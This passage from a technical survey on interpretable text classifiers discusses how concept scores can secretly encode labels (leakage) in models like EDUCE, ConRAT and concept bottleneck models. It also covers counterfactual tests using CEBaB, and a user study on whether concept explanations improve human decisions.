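Concept scores can hide a code as well. Identifying one of DBpedia's 14 classes takes $\log_2 14$, or about 3.8 bits, while the 1,024 patterns of EDUCE's ten presence scores can carry ten bits. Four scores would be enough if the model simply numbered the classes:

| Class | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
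| Plant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Village | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Film | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Four binary scores can form 15 patterns with at least one 1. EDUCE's linear classifier can distinguish them all if the weights for each class are its pattern $v$ divided by the length $\|v\|$. For a text about a village, the class totals are then 1.41 for Village and 1 each for Company and Plant. Concept 1 would be present in texts about both companies and villages, and no sensible name would fit it. If the task is to classify beer reviews as positive or negative, a single score could encode the label.

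This calculation shows only that such a code is possible. Readers can name several of EDUCE's news concepts, so the model evidently learned more than an arbitrary numbering. But EDUCE's concept accuracy can't rule out a code, because it measures only whether a classifier can distinguish one slot's excerpts from another's.

Other kinds of concept layer leave more room:

| Input to the predictor | Example | Room for information about the label |
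|---|---|---|
| Ten binary scores | EDUCE | at most 10 bits |
| Twenty real-valued scores | ECO-Concept | limited only by numerical precision |
| Five excerpts from a 184-word review | ConRAT | up to about 38 bits from the choice of excerpts, plus the meaning of the words |

In ConRAT, each excerpt can start at any of 184 words, so the starting positions of five excerpts can encode up to $5\times\log_2 184$, or about 38, bits. The predictor also interprets the words with a neural network, which can use patterns a reader wouldn't notice. But the reader can see the same words as the predictor. A real-valued score is harder to inspect. One beer could have an aroma score of 0.94 and another 0.91 because the first smells slightly better, or because the small difference encodes something else.

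*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in concept bottleneck models. Continuous concept probabilities raise accuracy but allow leakage, in which a concept's value carries information about the label that isn't part of the concept's meaning. Binary concepts trained independently of the final classifier resist leakage much better but reduce accuracy significantly.

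### Bottlenecks that let other information through

Leakage can occur even when every concept is labeled. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training requires the internal value $z_j$ to contain enough information to predict concept $c_j$, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, $z_j$ could encode the whole input.

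Their remedy adds a penalty that makes $z_j$ predictable from the concept label. Under their assumptions, the loss to minimize has this form, apart from constants:

$$\mathcal L_{pred}+\beta\sum_j\ell(\hat c_j,c_j)+\gamma\sum_j\big(z_j-g(c_j)\big)^2$$

For a binary concept, the target $g(c_j)$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. All inputs with the same concept label therefore get almost the same value, which can carry little other information. The multiplier $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

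Almudévar and colleagues tested this on images from Shapes3D, which contains computer-generated scenes, and CIFAR-10, which contains photographs. They left some attributes out of the concept lists and measured how much information $z$ contained about them beyond what the concepts did, on a scale from 0% (nothing) to 100% (everything).

| Model | Leakage, Shapes3D | Accuracy, Shapes3D | Leakage, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
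|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

In Shapes3D, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts were other properties of the scene. The ordinary model was still right every time, so it must have passed the shape through values that were supposed to represent something else. The stronger penalties stopped this leakage, and accuracy fell to about 30%. On photographs, the penalty hardly reduced leakage.

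This remedy doesn't work for a model trained with one label per text, because computing the penalty requires the true value of every concept. Leakage is also harder to define in such a model, because its concepts have no stated meaning until a person names them. The same information could be leakage under one name and part of the concept under another.

Cagliyan and colleagues avoid concept labels by separating the two stages. A frozen model describes each image, a program removes the class names from the description, and a text classifier predicts from the remaining text alone. They call this leakage-free by construction, since the classifier's training can't change the descriptions. That claim may be too strong, because the frozen model might recognise a bird and describe what that species usually looks like.

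A text model could separate the stages in a similar way. Li and colleagues trained a version of their model to select excerpts without using labels, and a separate predictor could learn from those excerpts. Training would then not reward the selector for encoding the rating, although its choices might still correlate with it.

### Tests that change one thing at a time

The simplest test is to remove an excerpt, and in ConRAT the effect on the prediction follows directly from the table of contributions. This shows how the predictor used the excerpt but not why the generator selected it. To learn why, a researcher has to delete words from the original review and rerun the whole model. In the hops example, deleting "fantastic" would often change the selected phrase and the prediction, which would expose the missing evidence.

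Cagliyan and colleagues rank phrases in image captions by how much the score for the correct class falls when they delete each phrase. They count any rise as zero, so their ranking can't show evidence against a class, such as a complaint in a positive review.

Swapping excerpts can reveal a code directly. A researcher could replace the generator's choice with a random passage about the same aspect. In the hops example, the predictor's accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%. The researcher could also swap in an excerpt from a different review that means the same thing, such as "the nose has some hops", and the prediction should barely change. The attacker in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* automates the search for selections that mislead the predictor.

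A third test switches a concept off. With the four-score code for DBpedia, switching off concept 1 would change the prediction from village to plant, and a reader would see at once that the concept has no ordinary meaning. In CLARITY, changing a single concept had almost no effect. Almudévar and colleagues found that setting several concepts to their true values sometimes made ordinary concept bottlenecks produce more errors, which they attribute to leakage.

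The most informative test is to edit the text so that only one aspect changes. CEBaB, the collection of restaurant reviews, includes reviews that people rewrote to change the description of the food, service, ambience or noise. Suppose "superb pasta, but a rude waiter" is changed to "bland pasta, but a rude waiter", and the model's probability that the review is positive falls from 70% to 30%. Changing the food lowered the probability by 40 points, so an explanation that implies a drop of only 10 points is wrong by 30.

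Restaurants with good food may also tend to have good service, but that correlation can't explain the difference within a pair, because the service stays the same. The pairs can also test what a concept means. A concept named "food" should respond when the text about the pasta changes, but not when only the text about the waiter does.

The accuracy figures for ECO-Concept and CLARITY on CEBaB measure only how often each model predicted the right rating, so we can't use them to answer these questions. CLARITY would probably do badly on such a test, since one of its concepts was almost equally active for all four aspects.

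### Whether concepts help people decide

A faithful explanation may still not help its reader. ConRAT's crowd study tested whether people understood an excerpt, and ECO-Concept's forward simulation tested whether they could predict the model's output. Someone who learned that "hops" goes with "positive" could pass the second test without knowing why the model made its prediction. Neither study tested whether people make better decisions with the explanations.

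Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in two studies in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each participant classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Participants weren't told whether their answers were correct.

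Each model used six concepts, which it had learned from concept labels. The email concepts included "time pressure", "reply request" and "attachment interaction". The table shows how often people gave the right answer.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

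For emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. But when the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts classified 68% of the emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. For birds, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support.

People who could change the concepts mostly did so where the model had detected them wrongly. For emails, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones, but their answers were no more accurate with changes (82%) than without (83%). For birds, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones, and accuracy was 88% with changes and 79% without. About a third of participants in each study never changed anything. Excluding these participants, accuracy on birds among people who could change the concepts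 was 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone, though Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who used the feature may have been more motivated.

Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when people find the task difficult and can easily check the concepts. A striped chest is easy to see in a photograph, but two people may disagree about whether an email creates time pressure. Concepts that a model finds by itself could be even harder to check, because people first have to work out what each one means.
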